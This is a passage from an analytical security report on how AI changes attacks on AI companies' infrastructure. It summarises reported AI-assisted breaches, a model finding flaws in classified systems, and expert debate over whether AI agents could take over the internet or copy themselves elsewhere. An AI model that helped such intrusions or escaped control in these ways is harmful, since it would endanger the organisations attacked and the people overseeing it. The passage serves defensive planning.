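### What AI makes cheaper

Other cases suggest that AI lets people attack more targets with less skill. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a beginner breached 14 companies with AI agents doing most of the work. According to The Hacker News' *CyberXero Uses Claude Code in Campaign That Stole Over 628,000 Ukrainian Records* (2026), an attacker who used Claude Code against Ukraine reached 429 website administration panels and took more than 628,000 records from four organisations. A lone hacker with AI may now achieve what took a group when RAND defined its attacker classes in 2024, so meeting SL2 or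 SL3 may protect a company less than it did then.

States use these tools too. *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026) describes a campaign against more than 20 government, intelligence, diplomatic and defence organisations. Anthropic matched it to the group behind the SolarWinds operation. The hackers broke into hotel Wi-Fi providers and redirected travellers to computers under the hackers' control. The same method could work on an AI company's travelling staff. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse Anthropic found between December 2025 and August 2026 involved its strongest models. But Anthropic can see only its own customers, and a state that runs an open-weight model on its own computers doesn't appear in any provider's records.

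AI could also make the more advanced routes easier. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. An unnamed official later said that the model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, in a test Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*).

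Neither man said what access the model had at the start, which matters a great deal for an air-gapped system. Even by the official's account, the model found flaws in highly secure systems within hours. This weakens the second premise of the argument from past breaches. If AI makes zero-days easy to find, a state that discovers the passwords are protected has less reason to give up.

AI will help attackers much less with physical limits. It can't make a capped cable carry data faster, and a state still needs someone to enter the building to open a server. Measures that rely on physical limits should therefore lose less of their effectiveness than those that rely on the attacker failing to find a flaw.

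### Whether established controls still work

In September 2026 several security experts argued that familiar measures could largely control the danger from AI hacking. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, Johnson (2026) quotes Matt Hartman, a former official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, who recommends monitoring AI agents, restricting their permissions and watching for unusual behaviour. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that AI agents could take over the internet within a year. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, criticised the warning for not explaining how the agents would do this or escape the police.

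They were mainly discussing AI agents that misbehave, and their reasons don't all apply to theft by a state. For example, Matt Tait, formerly of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, argued that a leading model could not copy itself and run elsewhere, because it needs very expensive machines, but a state can buy those machines.

Their general point still holds for many attacks. A hardware key won't work on a fake login page, however convincing an AI has made it, and an attacker can't exploit a flaw in a program they can't reach. More than 100 security experts also told the US government that Mythos models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as Finley reports. The experts wanted the government to lift restrictions that kept the models from defenders.

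### What AI offers defenders

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI could give defenders an advantage. AI can look for software flaws, detect intrusions and help staff respond on a scale that people could not manage before. An AI company is unusually well placed to use AI this way because it has its newest model before anyone outside does. It can spend months using that model to attack a copy of its own enclave and fixing the flaws it finds. It also has the source code and network plans, which an outside attacker first has to steal or work out.

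OpenAI has products to sell to defenders, and it acknowledges that the same abilities help attackers steal credentials and exploit flaws. The window helps defenders only if they repair the flaws they find, which OPM was slow to do. If an AI finds 500 flaws a month and staff can fix and test 300, the list of unrepaired flaws grows by 200 a month, and anyone who steals it learns where the network is vulnerable. AI can write many of the repairs too, but someone still has to check that they don't break anything and install them on every machine. This work is much easier in a small enclave with a few approved programs than across a whole company.
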